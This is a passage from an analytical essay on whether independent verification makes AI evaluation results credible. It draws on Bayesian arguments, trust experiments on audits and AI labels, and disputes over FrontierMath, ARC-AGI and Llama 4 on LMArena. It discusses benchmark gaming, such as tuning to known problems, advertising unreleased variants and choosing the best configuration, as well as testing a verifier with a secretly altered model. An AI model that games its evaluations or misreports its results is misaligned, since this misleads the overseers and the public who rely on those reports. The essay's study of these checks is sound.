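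She also can't say that an unfavourable report would lower her belief but a favourable one would leave it unchanged. On the standard account of rational belief, her present opinion has to equal the average of her possible opinions after the report, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. The undecided reader, for example, is at 63% and waiting for a verifier who is suspect for unrelated reasons. She should expect an 80% chance of a favourable report, which would raise her belief to 75%, and a 20% chance of an unfavourable one, which would lower it to 16%. The weighted average is 63%. So if an unfavourable report would count against M, a favourable one must count in its favour, and it counts for more the more likely she thought an unfavourable one was.

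*Rational Polarization* argues that people who can predict which way their opinions will shift may still be rational, and it rejects the standard assumptions that imply otherwise. On that view, a doubter who expects to become more doubtful whatever the verification finds is not necessarily unreasonable, although her critics would still want to know what the verification was for.

The same question applies to M's admirers. An investor who accepts a paid verifier's favourable report but dismisses its unfavourable one is rejecting the stronger evidence.

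Finally, could someone test her suspicion? If she thinks the evaluator picked easy requests, M should do noticeably worse on requests that she or another critic writes. If she thinks the developer dropped bad runs, its logs should contain more runs than it reported. If she thinks the verifier always sides with its clients, its past reports should all be favourable.

A run of favourable reports is weaker evidence of partiality if the claims the verifier examined were likely to be true. Suppose she gives the verifier a 50% chance of being partial and finds that its last ten reports were all favourable. If half the claims it examined were true, she can be 99.9% sure that it is partial. If developers brought it only claims with a 90% chance of being true, an impartial verifier would give ten favourable reports in a row about 14% of the time, and her suspicion should rise only to 88%.

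A planted case would be more informative. Someone could give the verifier a model secretly altered to answer dangerous requests and see what the verifier reports. If the report is favourable, a doubter's suspicion rises from 50% to 91%. If the verifier reports the problem, she should largely drop the suspicion, as long as the verifier didn't know it was being tested and thought the model belonged to a client it wanted to keep.

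### Suspicion that keeps growing

A determined doubter can reject a confirmed result by supposing that the verifier colluded with the evaluator, and that whoever vouches for the verifier did too. No report can refute this theory, because it predicts every favourable one. The doubter also breaks no rule of probability, since those rules govern how to revise a belief but not which belief to start with.

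A reader's prior beliefs largely determine what she concludes from a confirmed result. Suppose the evaluator and the verifier both report favourably, and an undecided reader thinks that they are either both impartial or both partial.

| Chance she first gave to both being partial | Her belief in the claim after two favourable reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 64% |
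| 90% | 52% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so a reader who ends at 52% needs to explain the 90%. She can't cite the confirmations, because the calculation already counts them. She needs another reason, such as a shared funder, a record of verifiers never reporting bad news, or a contract that lets the developer choose what the verifiers publish.

The chance that the evaluator, the verifier and a rival company are all partial towards the developer can't be higher than the chance that the first two are, so she can't make her theory more likely by including more parties. Suppose she keeps her 50% suspicion of the evaluator, and the verifier is a rival with a strong motive to expose any partiality. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival would collude if the evaluator were partial, and no chance otherwise. The chance that they are colluding is then 10%, and the rival's confirmation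 should raise her belief in the claim to 86%. To stay near 64%, she would have to explain why the rival was bound to collude with a partial evaluator.

That argument is strongest against theories that need many people to keep a secret. It is weaker against the capture that Kalkar and colleagues describe, which needs no agreement among evaluators, so its probability may be well above 1%. Someone who treats a verifier as certainly impartial is using the figure in the top row of the table, and she has to defend that figure too.

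## What experiments show about acceptance of verified results

Experiments on randomly chosen groups can measure how much a confirmation actually persuades people, whereas the calculations about M concern how much it should.

The experiments described here concern food research, election counts and labels on everyday AI products. The participants were ordinary adults rather than regulators or AI specialists, and none of them judged a safety test of a frontier model. The results may suggest how people would react to a confirmed refusal rate, but they can't establish it.

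### Safeguards around an industry partner

A food company that helps fund research on its own ingredients is in much the same position as an AI developer that pays for its own evaluation. Besley and colleagues followed their 2017 study of such partnerships with two experiments on safeguards, reported in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*. They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. All participants read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats are harmful, and that critics doubted earlier results because of researchers' conflicts of interest.

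In the first experiment, 1,263 people read about a partnership between two or three of Purdue University, the food company Kellogg's, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-governmental organisation (NGO). Some read nothing more, and the rest also read about one safeguard. The safeguard was an arm's-length contract that gave the university's scientists sole control over the study's design, interpretation and publication, a promise to release all the data and analyses at the end, or an advisory board with members from government, industry, NGOs and other universities. Everyone then rated six statements about how fairly the partners would behave, on a scale from 1 to 7.

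The average rating was about 1.02 points lower when the university's partner was Kellogg's instead of the NGO. An arm's-length contract raised ratings by 0.42 points and an advisory board by 0.28. Open data raised them by 0.17, but that increase could easily have been chance. The contract, the most helpful safeguard, therefore made up for about two-fifths of the drop.

In this experiment, adding the NGO to the partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's had almost no effect. The partnership still scored 0.96 below the one without Kellogg's. This is the experiment's nearest equivalent to a developer inviting a campaign group to join its evaluation in the hope of reassuring critics.

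In the second experiment, 1,076 people read about Purdue with either Kellogg's or the NGO, and about any combination of the safeguards.

| Safeguards | Fairness rating with Kellogg's | Fairness rating with the NGO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 5.81 |
| Arm's-length contract | 4.88 | 5.51 |
| Advisory board | 4.61 | 5.91 |
| Open data | 5.17 | 5.68 |
| Contract and board | 4.81 | 5.73 |
| Contract and open data | 5.20 | 5.81 |
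| Board and open data | 4.76 | 5.63 |
| All three | 5.01 | 5.70 |

Safeguards made little difference to the partnership that people already thought fair. When Kellogg's was involved, one safeguard raised the rating by 0.41 on average. Compared with one safeguard, two raised the rating by a further 0.05 and three by a further 0.15, but either of these small gains could have been due to chance. All three together brought the rating to 5.01. If their separate effects had added up, it would have reached 5.76, almost the same as the rating for the partnership without Kellogg's.

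Besley and colleagues write that using all three safeguards gave no substantive increase over using none, but this seems to be a mistake. The coefficient they refer to measures whether the three did better together than their separate and paired effects would predict. The rating itself rose by 0.56, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Using all three therefore helped, but much less than leaving the company out.

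It isn't clear which safeguard works best. The advisory board helped in the first experiment but hardly at all in the second, while open data showed the opposite pattern. The researchers attribute this to chance and advise against ranking the safeguards. Open data comes closest to letting outsiders check a result for themselves, but it reassured some people even though the study hadn't happened yet and there was no data to look at.

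We probably can't learn much about determined doubters from these experiments. Even with Kellogg's involved and no safeguards, the average rating was above the midpoint of 4, so most participants were lukewarm rather than hostile. The researchers chose trans fats partly because the subject wasn't politically divisive, and they expected weaker effects on a divisive one. They also left out anyone who later failed to recall the partners or the safeguard, a test that many people who glance at a system card would fail.

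Participants also judged a study that was only planned, so they had no finding to accept or reject. Someone can think a study will probably be fair and still be reluctant to accept its conclusion.

### Hearing that an audit confirmed the count

Unlike the trans fat experiments, elections offer a case where many people already disbelieve the result. After most American elections, officials audit the count by comparing a sample of paper ballots with the machine totals. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compiled these audits for an election whose result a large part of the losing side rejected.

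In the working paper *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hearing about an audit makes people more confident. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 Americans. Most Republicans in the sample thought that more than 5% of ballots are miscounted on average. Only 13% of Republicans chose "less than 1 percent", which Jaffe and colleagues consider the realistic answer, while most Democrats chose it.

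The researchers told one group only that a recent presidential race "was called in favor of the Democrat". A second group also read that officials had conducted audits, none of which had changed the outcome. The other two groups read all of this and also read that one state's audit had found a difference in the total vote count. The difference was 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other.

An audit message that only confirmed the result had no detectable effect on confidence that the right candidate had won (a change of 0.005, with a standard error of 0.027). Mentioning the 0.02% discrepancy raised confidence by 0.060 compared with the group that heard of no audit, and mentioning the 1% discrepancy raised it by 0.055. Both gains are small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. None of the three messages clearly affected whether people thought the election was accurate and secure, or whether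 they thought officials had counted votes as voters intended.

The evidence that admitting an error makes an audit more believable is weak, although a report with some bad news may be harder to dismiss as a whitewash. The researchers made nine comparisons, and only two were statistically significant, both narrowly. When they included respondents who had failed attention checks, the gain from the 1% discrepancy fell to 0.034 and was no longer significant.

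The failure of bare confirmation is also uncertain. The estimated effect is 0.005, with a margin of error from about −0.05 to 0.06, so the true effect could be as large as the gains from the other two messages. If bare confirmation raised confidence by 0.06, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about four times in ten.

The comparison group may also have made the effect look smaller than it was. Before the questions began, every respondent read that audits confirm election results by checking whether officials counted ballots properly. Nobody told the comparison group that there had been no audit, and many of them may have assumed there was one. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an election without an audit. A reader of M's system card would be in a similar position if she assumed that somebody had checked the 98%.

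Among participants who heard of no audit, Democrats were about 0.45 more confident than Republicans that the right candidate had won, a gap more than seven times the largest average gain from any message. Among Republicans, who had the most reason to doubt a Democrat's victory, confidence rose by about 0.03 when the message only confirmed the result, by 0.10 when it mentioned the 0.02% discrepancy, and by 0.03 when it mentioned the 1% discrepancy. Results for a single party are based on fewer people and vary erratically, so the 0.10 may not mean much. Even if it is real, it would close less than a quarter of the gap between the parties.

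The messages didn't name the auditors or describe what they had done, so a reader who suspected that the auditors shared the election officials' motives had little reason to change her mind. The result therefore doesn't show that Republicans were reasoning badly.

### The audits people preferred

Jaffe and colleagues also used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw three pairs of counties and, from each pair, picked the county whose election results gave them more confidence. The counties differed in the share of votes audited, the number of discrepancies found, who did the audit, who could see the findings, the office at stake, and the winner's party.

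People favoured counties that posted their audit findings publicly and avoided those that kept them from the public. This affected their choices more than any other feature. They also preferred audits of 10% of the votes to audits of 1%. The number of discrepancies, whether 0, 10 or 100 ballots, had no consistent effect.

The preference for publication makes sense, because officials who can withhold findings can publish only the flattering ones, just as a developer could commission five checks of M and publish only the most flattering.

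On average, an outside contractor inspired more confidence than state or local officials did. Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, but Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute the split to two reviews of the 2020 count, which led many Democrats to see an outside contractor as someone picked by the other party. In Arizona, the Republican-controlled legislature hired a company called Cyber Ninjas, and in Wisconsin the Republican speaker of the state assembly hired Michael Gableman, a former judge.

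People in both parties may have wanted an impartial auditor but disagreed about what makes an auditor impartial. Something similar could happen with M. If critics of the industry come to associate "independent evaluator" with firms that developers choose, the phrase will put them off, even as it reassures the developer's admirers.

The contractor result is also less certain than the publication result. When people rated each county separately instead of choosing between two, publication and the share of votes audited again mattered most, but the researchers don't list the contractor effect among the findings this method supported. Forced choices also show only which audit people prefer, not whether they believe either result, because someone who distrusts both counties still has to pick one.

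Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues later published the research in *Public Opinion Quarterly* as *Trust in the Count*. They describe their findings there as reinforcing "the expectation that audits do increase voter trust". This is much more positive than their working paper, in which they reported only "a very weak positive effect". In both versions, they conclude that how officials conduct an audit matters more to people than the discrepancy it finds.

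Jaffe and colleagues call this indifference to the discrepancy rational, because an error that doesn't change the winner shouldn't shake anyone's belief about who won. But Arizona requires a recount when the leading candidates are within 0.5% of each other, according to MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Post-election audits*, so an error of 1% of a state's vote is not trivial. People who react the same way to errors of 0.02% and 1% may be relying more on the sentence "none changed the outcome" than on the size of the error. Similarly, if a verifier found that M's refusal rate was 97% instead of 98%, or that it was 88%, readers might be equally content as long as the report said the model had passed.

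### Showing how the check works

A later experiment found clearer gains. In The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings*, four political scientists surveyed more than 6,000 Americans just before the November 2024 election. They randomly assigned people to see either a graphic about a real audit in one example jurisdiction or a graphic about recycling. The audit graphics covered the process, the results or both.

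All three audit graphics increased the share of people who were confident in that jurisdiction's elections. The graphic that broke the process into simple steps had the largest effect, and the one about results had the smallest, though it was still significant. The initial findings don't give the size of these gains. The Elections Group offers the graphics to election officials as templates, so it has some interest in their success.

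Several differences in design could explain why these people responded when Jaffe and colleagues' respondents barely did. A graphic with real data is a stronger message than a sentence saying that officials conducted audits. The comparison group saw a picture about recycling, which did not remind them that audits exist, whereas everyone in the earlier survey had read a description of audits. The larger sample also made smaller effects easier to detect.

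But the most important difference may be what people were judging. The earlier survey asked about a presidential race that a Democrat had won, on which most people would have had firm views. The later one asked about an example jurisdiction, and few people would have had any opinion of its vote counting. Confidence rose only in the example jurisdiction's count, not in those of people's own area, their state or the country.

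That is partly reasonable, since an audit of one county is little evidence about another. Likewise, a confirmed result for M shouldn't much increase trust in results for the developer's next model. But it also means the experiment didn't show anyone giving up a doubt they cared about.

Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, came closer to this by also asking people about their own county. They surveyed 2,439 Florida voters in two samples. One group saw the official audit report for their own county, another saw an interactive website about Leon County's audit, and a third saw neither. The website let visitors explore the audit's results and view images of the ballots.

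Case and colleagues conclude that seeing an audit can increase confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive displays are promising. They built the website themselves, so their conclusions call for the same caution as developers' tests of their own models. Few voters would recount thousands of ballots from images, but some may be reassured that they or their opponents could do so. M's developer could perhaps offer something similar by publishing the less dangerous requests and the verdict on every reply.

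The process graphic's success fits the theory that people judge a check largely by its procedure. A verifier who wants the public to believe its report on M might persuade more people by explaining in a few steps how it chose the requests and scored the replies than by printing "98% confirmed" in large type. The same kind of explanation could also help a developer with something to hide gain the public's trust.

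### When the sceptics are at home

Survey participants have to look at the message they are shown. A field experiment during the 2024 election campaign tested the effect of messages that people could ignore. Its lead author, Thad Kousser, also worked on the study of audit graphics.

Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes an experiment on about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston, Texas, whom a machine learning model had identified as likely to distrust election administration. From late September until just before the election, a randomly chosen half received a campaign of online videos, text messages, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about how officials enforce the laws that protect Texas elections. The researchers measured turnout for all the voters, and trust for the roughly 6,400 who answered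 a survey a month after the campaign began.

The campaign didn't increase turnout or general confidence in elections, or change beliefs about how often non-citizens vote illegally. It may have slightly increased trust in voting by mail. Similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments.

This is the only experiment here that singled out likely doubters, so its failure deserves more weight than the modest successes of the others. It also measured behavior, while the others relied on participants' reports of their own trust, which take no effort to change.

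However, the campaign described law enforcement rather than an audit, and it didn't present anyone with a confirmed result. The voters may also have ignored it. If only one in ten paid attention and gained as much confidence as people typically do in a survey, the group's average would rise by a tenth of that amount, which would be very hard to detect. So we can't tell whether the sceptics rejected the message or never took it in.

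The difference may not matter much to a developer, because people who distrust AI companies are unlikely to read a verifier's report. They may hear about it only from a news story or from someone who already agrees with them.

### Labels on AI products

Certification labels for AI tell customers that somebody has checked a system against a set of criteria. For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. They found that a label could increase people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high.

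de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with fictional AI products. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company where a system called MyJob decided who would get an interview. Some saw a label for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw no label. The second experiment added a more detailed label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The third used the detailed label and also included a low-stakes product that recommended music.

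| Experiment | Participants | Label | Increase in intention to use, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, mostly living in Germany | Simple | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly living in Germany | Simple | 2.21 |
| 2 | The same | Detailed | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846, chosen to represent the UK | Detailed | 0.55 for music, about 0.7 for job applications |

In every experiment, labels made people more willing to use the product, and in the first two the effect was very large. Trust also rose, which appeared to explain the greater willingness. But the same simple label on the same imaginary system had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Both samples were recruited through social media and direct messages, and may have included quite different people. In the third experiment, which had a larger and more representative sample, the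 detailed label's effect on people considering MyJob was less than a third of what it had been.

The smallest of these gains is therefore probably the best guide to how the general public would respond, and it is not negligible. The third experiment also did not show that labels matter more when the stakes are high, contrary to what Scharowski et al. had reported.

In a pre-registered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that trust seals generally had no effect on how much people trusted an AI system. However, trust increased among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

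Those two findings are compatible. If 40% of people trusted the issuer and gained half a point of trust from the seal, while everyone else's trust stayed the same, the average gain would be 0.2 points, which a moderately sized study could easily miss. The average would be even lower if some people trusted the system less after seeing a seal from an institution they disliked.

How the studies described the label's issuer may also explain much of their disagreement. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that "a foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness" had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the product. They also said that the criteria came from an expert group of the European Commission. Participants had no reason to suspect that the developer had chosen or paid the foundation. In effect, the researchers told them that the verifier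 was impartial and competent, which a doubter would dispute.

If so, the experiments with large gains show the effect of a label once people accept the verifier, and Wischnewski and colleagues show that many people don't. The second point needs care because researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution. People who trust certifiers may be more ready to trust a certified AI system for reasons unrelated to the seal, such as a generally trusting character.

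Wischnewski and colleagues also found that people most wanted a seal showing that somebody had verified the system, though they understood this kind of seal least. This preference fits the opinion polls in which large majorities favour outside checks on AI. But people who want verification without knowing what a verifier does have little basis for telling a good verifier from a bad one.

De Almeida and colleagues found that a label on one product also reduced trust in another, which they had explicitly described as having "not received a certification label". In a shop or on a website, customers would have to notice the missing label themselves. Supporters of auditing would welcome the effect, because a careful developer needs customers to notice when a rival has no certificate. But it would be unfair to a small developer whose model was just as safe and who couldn't afford the audit.

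### Whether better checks earn more trust

The label made people trust MyJob more, even though MyJob was fictional and nobody had examined it. In the first experiment, average agreement rose by 0.84 points on a set of statements about MyJob's goodwill and integrity, including one that it cares about the applicant's well-being. Few auditors would certify that software cares about anyone, though they can check whether it meets a list of criteria.

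Greater acceptance of verified results can't by itself rule out audit-washing. Researchers would also have to vary the quality of the check and test whether people trust the results more when the check is better.

In the election studies, people preferred audits that covered more ballots and that officials published in full, and both features make an audit better evidence. The audit's findings influenced them less. De Almeida and colleagues' detailed label raised trust more than the simple one, by 0.55 points on the questions about competence, but it only listed principles and gave no evidence that the product satisfied them. People may trust a check more because it looks thorough, without being able to tell whether it was.

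A good check is harder to recognize for frontier AI, because the signs are technical. Voters can see that auditing 10% of ballots is better than auditing 1%, but few people would know that M's refusal rate depends on the harness, or that a verifier who reuses the original 500 requests can't discover whether they were too easy.

An experiment on M could use the same methods. Researchers would first ask people how much they trust the developer, to identify the doubters. They would then show everyone the 98% result and tell one group plainly that nobody else had checked it. A second group would read that a verifier chosen and paid by the developer had confirmed the result. A third would read that a verifier with no such ties had confirmed it using new requests. A fourth would read about a check with a serious flaw, such as a scorer that mistook harmful replies for refusals, described clearly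 enough for an attentive reader to notice. If the fourth group trusted the result as much as the third, verification would be persuading people for the wrong reasons.

The experiment would need about 2,200 doubters, roughly 550 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of a sixth of a standard deviation, about what Jaffe and colleagues found. If a third of the public were doubters, the researchers would have to question about 6,600 people to find that many. The survey on audit graphics was close to that size, so the experiment is quite feasible.

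Regulators and specialists would be much harder to study because there are few of them. With 50 experts in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a gain of more than half a standard deviation, about three times what Jaffe and colleagues found among the public. Experts might also react very differently from the public, because they can read the methods, may know the verifier personally, and in some cases have already taken a public position on the developer.

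## What re-running settled in disputes over AI results

Real disputes over AI results have no comparison groups, and we know the views only of people who chose to speak. But the models were real, and some doubters explained their suspicions before anyone re-ran the test, then commented again afterwards. The disputed scores measured ability at mathematics, puzzles and conversation, and none came from a safety test like M's.

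### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its new model, o3, and reported that it had solved just over 25% of them. According to *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025), Epoch had scored earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, below 2%.

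OpenAI had run the test itself, which it could do because it had paid for the problems and had a copy of them. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support only on the day of the demonstration, in a new version of its paper, and did not yet explain what access OpenAI had. A contractor for Epoch then complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians had written problems under strict secrecy without learning who the customer was. Many people had assumed that no AI company would see the questions.

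Epoch then published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results. But it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role, and received it only in time for the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised for the secrecy and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

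This didn't satisfy everyone who commented on the post. One commenter asked how anybody could check that OpenAI had kept its word, and added that people often train on data without noticing. Another pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, because its researchers could try successive versions of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score.

Some complaints were not about accuracy. One commenter thought that contributors had wanted to help warn the world about dangerous AI, but had instead given OpenAI a target. Proving that the 25% result was correct would not have resolved this complaint and might have made it worse.

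Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. His point about incentives is debatable. A company that expects a later test on problems it can't see takes a risk by cheating, but it gets its publicity at once, and any correction comes months later.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and said that people should not take the company seriously unless it explained how it had used its access.

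### Why 25% became 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch published its own result, a score of about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025).

Epoch had not repeated the same test on the same model, though its result would have looked like proof to anyone who already suspected OpenAI of cheating. Crouse notes that OpenAI's figure came from a pre-release version. In its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch adds that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and that it and OpenAI had used different sets of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

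OpenAI had also been fairly open about the computing power. Mark Chen, its research chief, said during the December demonstration that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive" settings. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that the results OpenAI published at the time included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%.

The change of problems can't fully explain the drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 180, a model that solved the same 45 would have scored about 15.5% even if it had failed all the others. So the model, the harness or the computing power must account for much of the drop, unless OpenAI's figure was wrong. Epoch's run differed from OpenAI's in several of these at once, so it can't show how much each mattered.

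A smaller model, o3-mini, had already shown a similar gap, with OpenAI reporting 32% and Epoch measuring 11%. Two such gaps suggest a common cause. It could be OpenAI's harness, but a reader who suspects OpenAI of exaggerating could attribute both gaps to that instead.

Epoch's harness may also have lowered models' scores. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token limit tenfold, to a million per problem, because models were increasingly running out. If the earlier limit applied to o3 in April, the model may have solved fewer problems as a result. Both figures could therefore be accurate for the set-ups that produced them.

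The re-run is probably better evidence about Epoch than about OpenAI. Critics had wondered whether Epoch could judge OpenAI's models fairly after taking its money, and Epoch then published a figure far below OpenAI's claim. An unwelcome finding like this, or like the auditors' criticism of Facebook, is good evidence that the verifier isn't just trying to please the company.

### Testing on problems OpenAI couldn't see

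The 10% result couldn't establish whether OpenAI's access had helped its models. To test this, Epoch compared later models' performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with their performance on problems whose solutions it didn't have. A model tuned to the first group, deliberately or not, should do better on that group.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how many of the benchmark's private problems OpenAI has. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 290 private problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. OpenAI has all 290 and the solutions to 237. Tier 4 contains 48 private problems at research level, and OpenAI has 28 of them with their solutions. The results for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

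| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in the first row, meaning no sign that the model did well only on questions its developer knew. On Tier 4, both models did far better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which would be surprising if OpenAI had trained them on the answers. But the held-out problems might be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the others.

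On Tiers 1 to 3, the 10-point gap is in the direction a sceptic would expect. Epoch is right that it isn't statistically significant, but the test was weak. With 53 held-out problems, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true advantage could be anything from nothing to about 25 points. Epoch would need nearly 400 problems of each kind to detect a 10-point advantage reliably. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, so in principle it could have had somebody work out the answers.

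These results should lower suspicion somewhat, at least about the newer models. They can't resolve the original dispute, because nobody tested the pre-release version of o3 on held-out problems before OpenAI announced its score. Glazer said in January 2025 that Epoch was still writing those problems.

### Errors that no re-run would find

In January 2026, Epoch found a more basic fault in FrontierMath. Its scoring program had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and another problem was misstated. Solving both problems was worth about 4 percentage points to a model.

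In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

OpenAI and Epoch had both been running models on the faulty test, and more runs would not have exposed the faults. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30% of the problems, so no model gets credit for solving them. A model that can solve 60% of the good problems and 60% of the faulty ones will score 42%. It will score about 42% again for every verifier who repeats the test faithfully, even one chosen by its harshest critics.

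A weaker model that can solve 50% will score 35%. The stronger model still comes first, but both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from ten points to seven. These numbers are invented, but the real corrections seem to have followed the same pattern. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's own posts, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

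Epoch addressed the errors by examining the problems themselves, which is closer to an audit than to a re-run, and it did this on its own test without an outside verifier. The errors had made models, including OpenAI's, look worse, which is not what one would expect if someone had skewed the test to please its funder. Epoch appears to have been careless in places, or to have underestimated how hard it is to write hundreds of flawless research problems, but the errors are poor evidence of bias.

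A correct answer to a sound problem can also mislead, because Epoch scores only the final answer. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician Jay Pantone found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. A verifier would rightly count all of these answers as correct under the rules, but that would not establish whether they show the reasoning that FrontierMath is meant to measure.

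### A puzzle score that outsiders couldn't repeat

The December demonstration of o3 also included a score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. This score came from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, rather than from OpenAI. ARC Prize measured it on puzzles that it doesn't publish. The model got 76% with limited computing power and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limits.

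In April 2025, ARC Prize tested the publicly released version of o3. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got about 30 of those right (82%), so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. That range includes the December result of 88%, so the test neither confirmed nor contradicted it. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off its leaderboard and warned that the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier.

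In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus took the early reports of these tests as a failed replication. He wrote that the episode reminded him of Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and called the FrontierMath gap for o3-mini "a very bad look". He said his trust in OpenAI had never been high and was now "extremely low".

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives a less sinister explanation. OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The company had tuned the released version for chat and other products, and customers could not buy as much computing power per question as the preview had used. OpenAI also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

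The comparison with Theranos therefore goes too far. An outside body had measured the high score with its own test, and Marcus had no obvious reason to believe that body in April but not in December. His complaint makes more sense as a complaint about advertising. People who watched the demonstration would naturally expect the o3 product to perform like the model they had seen, and it didn't. The April results supported him on that point, and he could reasonably trust OpenAI's next demonstration less.

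He also wrote that nobody really knew how good o3 was. That was fair too, since a customer in April 2025 could find scores of 41%, 53%, 76% and 88% for models of that name, all from the same verifier on the same test.

### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

Meta had a similar problem the same month. It released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

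In the announcement, quoted by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Meta attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version". This disclosed that the rating belonged to a special version, though a hurried reader could easily miss it. The version people could download was different.

LMArena responded to the resulting questions by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests, with the visitors' questions, both answers and the votes, so that anyone could look for a pattern. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who had to scroll down to 32nd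 place to find it.

Nothing in the published contests shows that the 1417 rating was wrong. Visitors apparently preferred the experimental model's answers, and a verifier who re-ran the contest with that model would probably have found a similar rating. That confirmation would have been accurate but almost useless to anyone thinking of using Llama 4, because the experimental model was not the one people could get. Testing the available model was more informative, and LMArena could do that without Meta's help because Meta had published it.

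A commenter in Mowshowitz's newsletter also claimed that Meta probably entered seven or more versions and advertised the best. If seven versions were equally good, the highest rating among them would be about 1.35 standard errors too high on average, just as picking the best of ten harness configurations overstates a score. The commenter's evidence, a Reddit discussion of possible prototypes, is thin. The 2,000 contests couldn't settle the matter either, because they don't show how many versions Meta had tried.

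According to AiNews, Meta replied that it often experiments with different versions, and that this one was "chat optimized" and also happened to do well on LMArena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also changed its rules to prevent similar confusion.

People inside Meta also changed their minds, if Yann LeCun's account is right. LeCun, one of the company's most senior AI scientists, told the Financial Times as he left to found his own company that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different tests. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was leaving on bad terms and may have wanted to distance himself from Llama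 4, but his account fits what LMArena had found, and he had spent more than a decade at the company.

### Two accurate scores for GPT-6 Astra

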